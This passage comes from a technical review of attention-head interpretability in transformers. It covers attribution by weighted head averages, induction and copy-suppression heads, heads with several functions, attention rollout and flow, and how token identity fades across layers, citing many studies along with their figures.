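The plain average did especially badly for Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model answered a question about a football match by listing field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. A head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the text, but the all-head average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Phi's large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, while the other two models' are spread more evenly. This may be why averaging hurts Phi more, since most layers would dilute the useful ones.

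Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients trained on the task itself, and those learned from single tokens also worked for sentences. A head's usefulness for attribution therefore seems to be fairly stable across texts.

The comparison favours the learned coefficients in one respect, because training maximises a quantity close to the linear datamodeling score. A practical test on HotpotQA is more independent. Each question in this dataset needs two of several passages, and the others are distractors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model to answer again. Choosing passages with the learned coefficients improved the answers more than using the plain average or 32 ablations per question.

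Even with perfect coefficients, adding up scores would have two limitations. First, it ignores interactions. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may not change the answer, while removing both does. Second, attention contributes to the model's whole prediction, not only to the token it outputs. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to evidence for both, so some of its attention when it outputs "cat" is to evidence for "dog".

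### Choosing heads by concept or by distance

A simpler approach is to average only some of the heads. These can be chosen with the ranking described above, which orders heads by what they write towards the answer. Two other studies chose heads by what they attend to.

Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model. In its cross-attention heads, the queries come from positions in the image and the keys from the words of the prompt, so the attention weights on a word such as "monkey" form a map of where the model uses that word. An existing method, DAAM, averages these maps over all 128 heads and all generation steps.

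To find the heads that respond to animals, the researchers used a scoring method from their earlier work. While the model generates random pictures, the method gives each head one word from each of 34 concepts and counts how often the animal word gets the most attention. The researchers then averaged the maps from only the 30 highest-scoring heads. To test the averaged maps, they generated 100 pictures of ten kinds of animal, marked every place where the map exceeded a threshold, and compared this region with an outline of the animal from a segmentation model. The table shows the mean overlap (the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together).

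| Heads averaged | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| 20 most relevant | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.539 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.465 |

Choosing 30 heads raised the best overlap from 0.754 to 0.777. This gain is not very secure, because Park, Ko and colleagues chose the number 30 using the same animal benchmark. Selecting 20 heads did worse than the plain average at all three thresholds, and selecting 40 did worse at one. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger and is better evidence that the heads do different things.

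Separating the heads helped most clearly with a prompt that had two readings. Given "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The map for "mouse" averaged over all heads highlighted both. The map from the heads relevant to animals highlighted only the animal, and the map from the 30 heads most relevant to electronics highlighted only the device. The average over all heads fairly summarizes where the word had an effect, but it hides that different heads followed different meanings.

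Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, grouped heads by how far back they attend on average. They averaged the attention patterns of the 30% with the shortest distances (the local group) and, separately, the 30% with the longest (the global group). In the local average, attention stays close to the current token within a phrase and goes further back when a new phrase begins. The global average shows a few tokens that many later positions attend to.

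Averaging the local and global groups of heads together would blur both signals. Suppose the look-back distance, capped at 10 tokens, jumps from 2 to 6 in the local group at the start of a phrase while the global group stays at 10. The combined average rises only from 6 to 8, half the original jump, and any variation in the global group makes the jump harder to see.

Li, Dong and colleagues used the two averages to adjust reinforcement learning. They started from GRPO, a standard method that gives every token in a response the same credit for the final result, and multiplied the credit by up to 1.5 for tokens that begin a phrase or attract a lot of attention from later tokens. On Countdown, a number puzzle, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 52.6% to 63.1%. Giving the extra credit to random tokens instead raised it to 55.0%, and giving it to tokens where the model was unsure what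 to write raised it to 57.7%. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 39.4 to 43.2, but fell to 32.5 when the extra credit went to the tokens that ranked lowest.

So the group averages identify tokens worth reinforcing. But none of these comparisons includes tokens chosen from an average over all the heads, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from grouping the heads.

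### Where the plain mean holds up

Selection doesn't always help. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) found in *A²* that among vision transformers trained without labels, smaller ones are better at locating the main object in a picture. On a set of bird photographs, the smallest DINOv2 model put 82% of its last-layer attention inside the box around the bird, and the largest put 61%.

An average over more heads tends to be more diffuse, and the largest model has 24 heads per layer while the smallest has 6. Head averaging may therefore have made the largest model's maps more diffuse, so Rammohan and colleagues tried other ways of combining its 24 heads. Using a dataset of dog breeds with misleading backgrounds, they cropped each picture around the peaks of the combined map and trained a simple classifier on the crops.

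| Combination of the 24 heads | Attention on the top 10% of patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 50% | 86.3% |
| Entropy-weighted mean, favouring sharper heads | 51% | 86.3% |
| Mean of the 6 heads with the lowest entropy | 72% | 85.7% |
| Maximum over heads | 58% | 85.0% |

None of the alternatives beat the plain mean. Keeping only the six sharpest heads concentrated the map on objects other than the one in the foreground. Crops from the smallest model's plain mean gave 91.0% with the same classifier, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of pooling.

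A head with low entropy is focused, but not necessarily on anything useful, and in a language model it is often focused on a sink. In an example with three positions (the sink, "Sally" and "visiting"), an idle head gives them weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, a useful head gives them 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, and a third head spreads its attention evenly. In the entropy-weighted mean, each head counts in proportion to log 3 minus its entropy. For learned pooling, we assume ablations have shown that only the useful head matters.

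| Pooling | Sink | "Sally" | "visiting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Maximum | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Entropy-weighted mean | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Learned coefficients (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Entropy weighting removes the diffuse head but gives the idle head about two thirds of the total weight, so "Sally" receives less than in the plain mean. Taking the maximum keeps the 0.80, which averaging would dilute, but it also keeps the largest stray weight from any head, and larger models have more stray weights. The resulting values no longer add up to 1. The learned coefficients do best here by construction, but their quality depends on the ablations used to learn them.

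The successful methods used information about the target. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how the response changed when they removed text, and Park, Ko and colleagues looked for heads that respond to animals. The three alternatives in the vision study used only the attention values, so its result is evidence against sharpening a map, but it did not test learned coefficients. The test was also fairly coarse, since a small change in the map may not move a crop.

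Another difference is how many heads attend to the same thing. If most heads attend to the same object but have different errors, averaging cancels some of those errors, and dropping heads loses part of that benefit. This could explain why the all-head map for animals was already good, and why 20 heads did worse than 128. Averaging helps less when the question is which of three numbers a response came from, because only a few heads may attend to those numbers.

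Even in the vision study, the default map failed when the task concerned something other than the main object. When the task was to sort photographs of faces by hair colour, the attention went to the face or the body. Rammohan and colleagues used the hair-colour labels to train a small network of about 3,000 parameters that adds a correction to the map. Accuracy on the hardest group, blond men, rose from 23% to 66%. The correction changes the finished map rather than the weighting of the heads, but like the learned coefficients, it depends on information that the attention weights don't contain.

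## Can one number or label sum up a head?

Choosing heads by concept or by distance only works if a head does much the same thing on every prompt. People usually check this with another average. They run the model on many prompts, compute an average score for each head, and, if the score is high, name the head after the behavior it measures. The best-known example is the induction head.

### The induction score

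In a text of the form A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and makes the model more likely to write B again. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before it, and so can record at B's position that the preceding token was A. The induction head's query at the second A then matches that record in B's key.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens rule out heads that attend to a word only because it is a plausible next word.

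The first condition gives a score. Let P be the set of pairs (i, j) in which position j comes right after an earlier copy of the token at position i. Then

induction score = (1/|P|) Σ Aᵢⱼ, summed over the pairs in P

In "red fox sat red fox", the pairs run from the second "red" to the first "fox" and from the second "fox" to "sat". Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on these pairs average to a score of 0.5, and so do two weights of 0.5.

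The score does pick out heads that matter. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing the 1% or 3% of heads that scored highest made models worse at learning from examples in the prompt. Blocking only the induction pattern in those heads hurt performance about as much as removing them.

Turning the score into a label requires a cut-off. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 0.3, where an untrained model scores about 0.006. But the same head can fall on either side of the cut-off depending on the test text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 when only one token matched and above 0.7 when the match was longer. Head 5.5 already scored 0.7 on short matches.

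The difference also appeared in ordinary text. Kissane and colleagues took passages with a match of at least two tokens and changed a word to shorten the match to one. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. In a repeated random sequence, every match after the first token of the repeat is at least two tokens long, so the standard test measures head 5.1 almost only under conditions that suit it. Many heads may favor longer matches to some degree. In Mistral-7B, according to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), a token that follows a two-token match gets more than twice the attention of one that follows a single-token match.

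### Matching on rhyme, translation and kinship

The score only counts pairs in which the earlier token is identical to the current one. In May 2026, Anthropic used its HeadVis tool to study a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" had not appeared before, so the score doesn't count this pair. QK attributions, which split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, showed that a feature for the vowel sound at the query matched a feature for "line break after an 'ee' sound" at the key. The head then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would.

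Anthropic found other heads that match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, items in the same place in two lists, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Literal copying was common in early layers, and this looser kind of induction was common in the middle ones.

A high score doesn't show that a head only copies literally, either. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters. (The copying score runs from −1 to 1.)

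| What the head was seen doing | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating text word for word | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translating between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matching lines that follow the same template | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The head that repeats text word for word has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three. The template head was tested on lines such as "July bird: 0", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. About 65% of its attention from the colons went to earlier lines of the right type.

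Other heads handle meaning, and the standard test can easily miss them. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words made of several tokens. They took each head's output on a prompt with a repeated word, inserted it into a prompt without the earlier copy, and measured how much more likely the word's second token became. They scored heads for copying single random tokens in a similar way, and the two sets of scores were uncorrelated. The whole-word heads tend to attend to a word's last token, whereas the induction score measures attention to the next token.

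Disabling the top whole-word heads in Llama-2-7B hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms but not word-for-word copying. Disabling the top single-token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense and made it paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar separation for heads that continue abstract patterns such as ABA, whose scores were largely unrelated to prefix matching.

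### One head with three jobs

Anthropic also examined a head in an early layer of Haiku that earlier work had described as measuring line width. On a broad range of text, the head did three things:

- It attended from a line break to the previous line break, which is the line-width job.
- It attended between the parts of a split word, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
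- It attended from the last three digits of a year to the "1" at the start.

The last two usually involve neighbouring tokens, so a previous-token score would combine them and miss most of the first.

To check whether the three jobs were separate within the head, and not just to a human reader, the researchers collected the queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three jobs formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. Anthropic treats such clusters as a hint, since vectors can differ along directions that don't affect attention. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each do one job and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

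Even "joins the halves of years" is too broad a description, because the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit.

An attention head can do several jobs and keep their results separate, because it can write each result in a different direction. A single neuron in a feed-forward layer writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its jobs.

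Such heads may be the norm. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten output features most associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two functions. Judging features by eye is a rough method, but they also tested one head, 10.2, without using features. Disabling it harmed both digit copying and web address completion more than disabling any other head in its layer. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes an earlier example, a head that mainly predicts the next item in a sequence but also completes acronyms.

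### One job that is hard to describe

Anthropic's second case was the head that helps Haiku answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option. None of the head's strongest examples in the full dataset was a multiple-choice question. The head also attended to relevant content in sentiment classification and dialogue. In each case, a key feature that marked some content as relevant matched a query feature that indicated the model was about to produce that content, and the head copied what it attended to.

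The head could be doing one general job or many jobs with the same structure. The principal component view showed a single cloud with no clusters. But different tasks used different features, and the multiple-choice query feature and the sentiment key feature were never active together.

The researchers therefore looked at what the head's key matrix does to the "correct answer" feature. After this transformation, the features closest to it were other kinds of "relevant content", although they were nearly perpendicular to it in the residual stream. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the line-width head's year features, they found only other year features nearby. This suggests that the answer-selection head treats different kinds of relevant content alike, and Anthropic's best guess is that the head has one function.

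The researchers are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a few examples and have no precise description to test. The label "selects answers" is clearly too narrow. "Attends to whatever is relevant to the next word" fits every example so far, but is so loose that it's hard to say what would count against it.

### Attending to the city that doesn't belong

In Anthropic's third case, average attention wrongly suggested that the head connects related names. The tokens with the highest mean attention, as queries and as keys, were mostly places, with some people and sports teams. But the head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd and not from "Nets", the team he is best known for.

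The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. This would happen about 20% of the time if the head's attention didn't depend on which country each city was in.

They then computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, and subtracted the mean query and the mean key.

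| Vectors compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

So the head reverses a similarity already present in the residual stream. It lowers the scores of a country's own cities, and the foreign city gets the attention because its score isn't lowered. If the head dimension is 64 and all the centred vectors have length 8, the foreign city's score is 0.48 × 8 = 3.84 higher than the others', which gives it about 47 times the weight of each of them, other things being equal.

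Mean attention can't show this rule because the rule depends on the specific match between query and key. A head that attended to matching cities could have the same averages, just as the "self" and "other" heads did in the earlier two-token example.

The test sentences show that the rule exists, but not how much of the head's behaviour it covers. Many of the head's examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit the rule. Some aren't about places, and others involve places that all belong to the same region. Anthropic thinks the rule is only part of what the head does with places.

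### Accounting for a head's whole effect

Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that some heads in GPT-2 Small push against the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argued that the main job of one such head, head 7 in layer 10, is to stop the model from repeating words across all kinds of text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

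The weights support both halves of this description. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a query consisting only of the prediction of a token matches that token's own key best.

To find out how much of the head's effect on real text this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from its output:

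1. At each position, they kept the contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with averages.
2. From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.
3. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal (D₁), and how far they moved when an average replaced the head's whole direct effect (D₂).

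The share explained, 1 − D₁/D₂, was 76.9%. It was 95.2% with step 1 alone and 81.1% with step 2 alone, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes.

Because the figure is an average over a large collection of web text, a few well-chosen prompts can't inflate it. However, the test keeps the head's real attention weights for the selected tokens, so it doesn't show that anyone could predict how strongly the head will attend to them. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when or how much the head suppresses.

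Later work shows that the label "suppressor" can cover different mechanisms. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed a 160-million-parameter model through training, on a task where it temporarily did worse than chance. Copying heads were already doing harm at step 1,800, and suppressor heads reliably helped only from step 6,000. This order fits the idea that suppression corrects excessive copying. But in the small models studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), heads that look like suppressors work in parallel with the copying heads, so they can't respond to what those heads write.

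Suppression also seems to be common. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) labels heads from their weights alone, using 20 relations such as translation. Between 20% and 36% of the heads it could classify suppress at least one relation.

### Sorting patterns automatically

Studying heads one at a time is slow. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treated attention patterns as pictures and trained an image model to fill in their missing parts, using 72 million patterns from three StarCoder2 models that write code. They then used the image model's internal representation to group each head's patterns on about 110,000 inputs, most of them pieces of Java code.

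Some heads produced only a few kinds of pattern and others a wide variety, especially in the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. As a control, Katzy and colleagues fed the models random tokens. Square-shaped patterns disappeared but a diagonal one remained, so a diagonal pattern alone doesn't show that a head is responding to the code.

One could predict with 55% to 70% accuracy whether the next token would be right from the group each head's pattern fell into, where guessing would give 50%. Katzy and colleagues then disabled the most informative heads. When the model predicted the ends of lines, this corrected a net 271 of 2,000 predictions at best, but disabling too many heads made every prediction wrong.

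But disabling a few heads could help whether their patterns were associated with right answers or with wrong ones, so the association doesn't show whether a head helps or hurts. Katzy and colleagues say that their method identifies patterns and doesn't explain them. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) similarly says that its names for clusters of heads describe attention profiles, not established functions.

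### Testing a label

Testing a head on a wide range of prompts can show whether a label covers most of what the head does. It is less useful for identifying what the head responds to, because many properties of real text vary together. Controlled inputs can separate these properties.

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) found heads in GPT-2 Small that appeared to test whether a token had occurred before, but had to withdraw that label for one of them, L3H0. Its rate of false alarms rose with the number of different tokens in the text, and a theoretical formula fitted the curve almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). However, the texts with more different tokens were also longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, L3H0 gave a false alarm for every new token, even when only five different tokens had come before. Ordinary heads chosen as controls did the same. L3H0 simply attends to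 earlier text, and the good fit came from the differences in length.

A precise label should also predict attention on new text. Hayes, Li and Andreas had a language model write short Python programs that predict each head's attention pattern from the words alone (*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, 2026). They then measured how much the predicted and real patterns overlapped on new stories. For every pair of positions, they took the smaller and the larger of the two weights, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. With the best program for each head, the overlap averaged 69% in GPT-2 Small and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

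Attention sinks inflate these figures. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, a program that always assigns 100% to that token scores 0.9/1.1, or 82%, without describing how the head attends to the rest of the text. Programs of this type were the best fit for a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, and Hayes and colleagues warn that the category may hide large differences in behaviour.

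They therefore also replaced the models' real patterns with the programs' patterns, starting with the best-fitting heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% when only 5–10% of the heads were replaced. But a head that does nothing is easy to replace, so deleting the heads is a fairer comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, the programs did better than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, they did no better until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, probably because the first heads replaced were mostly sinks. For those heads, neither a high score nor a harmless replacement is evidence that the program describes a useful job.

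*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* measures how badly an average describes each head by comparing the head's output on a particular text with the output predicted from its average attention between types of token. Early in training, replacing every head in three Pythia models with its average left their performance on real text unchanged. The replacement began to hurt performance around the stage when induction heads form. In trained models, the heads that departed most from their averages included many already known for learning from the prompt.

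## Does attention to a position mean attention to the word there?

The word at a position may have little to do with why a head attends there. Researchers usually describe heads in terms of words, as in "attends from 'Knicks' to 'Kidd'", but only the first layer's heads read vectors that represent single tokens. Heads in later layers read vectors to which earlier layers have added information from elsewhere in the text.

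### How "a" came to stand for Zambia

Anthropic found a clear example while studying the head that attends from a country to the one city in a list that is not in that country. In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87.

In the QK attributions, the strongest interaction was between an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambia feature at the key. The only earlier word related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, so the researchers looked for heads that attend from "a" to "chikumbuso". They found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes the same Zambia features that the later head's keys respond to. This is called K-composition because one head's output changes another head's keys.

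In this example, as with cities, the head attends between two things that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so the mismatch with Zambia explains only part of the attention from "Ivory". These swaps change only the query. Removing the Zambia features from "a" would test whether the attention depends on them.

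Punctuation can also carry information from earlier words. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models store the sentiment of a phrase at the comma or full stop after it, and that these marks can matter as much as the phrase itself. The experiment replaced activations at commas and froze the attention patterns, because the model could otherwise have stopped attending to the commas. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), GPT-2 still answered questions well when only the full stops and question marks kept their activations in a later layer, and failed when only those activations were set to zero. The results varied by model, and no layer of Gemma showed both effects.

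*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting commas, articles and other common words from prompts lowered benchmark scores, even when they were irrelevant to the task. This is weaker evidence, since deleting words also makes the text ungrammatical.

A comma with a large column total may therefore be a sink that passes on almost no information, or it may hold a summary of the clause before it. The attention weights alone don't show which.

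### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. The first, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. Average the heads' patterns in each layer to get a single pattern A.
2. Replace A with Ã = (A + I)/2. The identity matrix I, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, represents the residual connection, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged.
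3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers, with later layers on the left. For two layers, this gives Ã₂Ã₁.

Each entry of the result is the sum of all the paths from one input word to one final position, where each path contributes the product of its weights. The example below uses three words from the Zambia text with invented weights.

| Row in layer 1 | Averaged pattern | After mixing in the identity |
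|---|---|---|
| "chikumbuso" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| "a" | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) |
| "Ivory" | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |

Suppose the "Ivory" row in layer 2 is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which becomes (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Its rollout is

0.1 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6 × (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.28, 0.24, 0.48)

In layer 2, "Ivory" attends three times as much to "a" as to "chikumbuso". In the rollout, "chikumbuso" scores slightly higher than "a", because 0.12 of its score of 0.28 comes through "a".

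The second method, attention flow, treats the same mixed weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow between an input word and a final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The three paths from "chikumbuso" to "Ivory" carry 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. The totals for "a" and "Ivory" are 0.4 and 0.6. The three words' totals add up to more than 1 because the method calculates each word's flow separately and can use the same pipe for several words.

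Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that has no causal mask and predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the prediction changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between this change and each measure of attention.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
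| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Tracing the weights back with rollout or flow helps a lot in the later layers. But raw attention in layer 1, where each position still holds its own word, did about as well as either method did over all six layers. Both methods did poorly on DistilBERT, a sentiment model. In its last layer, the correlation with the gradient for each input word, another measure of importance, was 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its comparisons because it was too slow.

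### What rollout leaves out

Rollout needs only attention weights, so it makes several strong assumptions:

- Every position's value vector counts equally, whatever its length or direction.
- The heads in a layer are interchangeable, so a path can combine one head's attention with another's even if the second head ignores what the first one wrote.
- Feed-forward layers and normalisation don't affect how much of each word remains.
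- Attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer.

Rollout also misses the mechanism in the Zambia example, where information from "chikumbuso" raised the attention weight by changing the key at "a". Rollout takes the weights as given and treats them as if information flowed along them. It would therefore assign "chikumbuso" a contribution to "Ivory" even if the later head's OV circuit passed on nothing about Zambia.

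Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, gives the example of two positions that attend only to each other. Mixing in the identity gives both positions the same row, (0.5, 0.5). The model's vectors at these positions may still differ, because they depend on what the head writes, which rollout leaves out. If the head copies vectors unchanged, both positions end up with x₁ + x₂. But if its OV circuit doubles them, the first position holds x₁ + 2x₂ and the second holds x₂ + 2x₁, which are different.

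Rola also found that rollout wrongly represents the positions as nearly identical in DINOv2-L, an image model with 24 layers. The Dobrushin coefficient measures the largest difference between any two rows of a matrix, from 0 if all rows are identical to 1 if some pair doesn't overlap. For the model's rollout, averaged over 512 images, the coefficient was 0.0022. According to rollout, then, every patch ends up with nearly the same mixture of the input. Yet the model's patch vectors are good enough for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth, so they must remain distinct.

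The fixed weight of one half is a large part of the problem in language models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced it with a measured weight for each layer:

λ = (‖new‖ + ‖attention output‖ − ‖old‖) / (2‖new‖)

Here "old" and "new" are the residual stream before and after the layer adds its attention output. If the old vector has length 10 and attention adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the new length is 10.05 and λ is about 0.05. With that λ at every layer, the residual connection alone preserves 0.95³⁶, or 16%, of the original over 36 layers, compared with about one part in 70 billion when λ is 0.5.

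They compared the resulting profiles with the measured influence of each input position on the next-token prediction, using ten language models and up to three text collections. The error was the average distance that the predicted influence would have to move along the text to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. It fell from 0.60 with the fixed weight to 0.09 with the measured weights. This large improvement is in averages over many texts, so it shows that rollout can predict how influence depends on position, but not that it can identify the word that mattered in a particular prompt. For models with rotary encoding, the method needed value and output matrices as well as attention weights.

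Abnar and Zuidema warned that in causal models the mask would bias both methods towards early tokens. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) found that rollout concentrated on a few unimportant tokens in three causal models and three that read in both directions, and that different sentences produced similar maps. Multiplying the layers together therefore doesn't remove attention sinks.

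### Attribution one layer at a time

Newer methods include more of the model's computation. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes several, including ALTI and AttnLRP. ALTI also accounts for the residual connection and normalisation, and AttnLRP passes relevance backwards from the output through each operation.

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) measures how much each position in one layer contributes to each position in the next. It uses integrated gradients, a method that moves the input in small steps from a baseline to its actual value and adds up each part's effect, so that the contributions sum to the total change in the output. The paper applies this method separately to each attention head and to the rest of the layer, combines the results, and checks them against a direct measurement of the whole layer.

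For BERT on 1,700 sentences, the best match had an average distance of 0.214 between the two sets of shares, equivalent to moving about 15% of the total contribution from one token to another. But the baseline for this result sets every position to the target position's own vector, which makes a position's contribution to itself zero. With an all-zero baseline, which includes that contribution, the best distance was 0.769, equivalent to moving 54%. The two distances use different reference measurements, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, a likely reason for the poor match with the all-zero baseline is that the two-part calculation holds the residual connection fixed, while the direct measurement doesn't. The method is therefore least reliable for measuring how much of its own content a position keeps.

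Suzuki and colleagues also plotted the contributions for one sentence. The contributions came mostly from neighbouring words in the first layers, from related phrases further away around layer 4, and from the whole sentence in the last few layers. The researchers didn't measure this trend across sentences.

### How long does a position keep its word?

Early evidence on whether BERT's vector at a position keeps the word there depends on what "keeping" means. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a linear map from the vectors in each layer back to the input vectors, then picked the closest word in the same passage. This recovered 93% of the tokens from the last layer. The passages averaged only 58 tokens, so the task was much easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary.

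They also used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to each vector. The median share from a position's own word fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. An even split over 58 tokens would give each token 1.7%. In the last two layers, a position's own word was still the largest contributor for 70% of tokens. A position can therefore remain identifiable even when most of its content comes from other words.

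A word's identity looks weaker when measured without a trained map. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, took a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews and listed the vocabulary words closest to the vector at the position of "ashamed" at successive layers. "Ashamed" ranked first up to layer 9, second in layer 10, and outside the top five in layer 11. This is only one example, and the last layers of such a model are specialised for classifying reviews.

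The training task also matters. Mondal and Jagtap describe work by Voita and colleagues in which models trained to fill in hidden words partly lost token identity and then rebuilt it in the final layers. Models trained to predict the next word lost information about the past as they formed their predictions.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that in Llama models, the last token of a name or a multi-token word quickly loses information about itself and the tokens before it. Llama-2-7B, for example, splits "northeastern" into four tokens ending in "astern". A column labelled "astern" in an attention map would be misleading if that position has come to represent the whole word.

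*TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" have nearly identical vectors through most layers of a billion-parameter model when the surrounding sentence is the same. The vectors move apart again in the last few layers, although the paper argues that a distinction is permanently lost once the middle layers erase it. In a causal model whose inputs differ in only one token, the vectors can't move apart again unless they still differed at that position in the earlier layers.

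Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain conditions, different texts never produce exactly the same internal vectors. In billions of tests on six models, they found no two texts that did, and they recovered exact input texts from activations. The vectors therefore still contain the information about the text in principle, although a difference between them may be too small for a particular head to use.

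### What the loss of identity rules out

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, reject the assumption that vectors in deeper layers still correspond to words. They report that the cosine similarity between a position's vector and its original embedding fell substantially by the middle layers, though they give no figures. They conclude that attention patterns can't be treated as stable relations between words.

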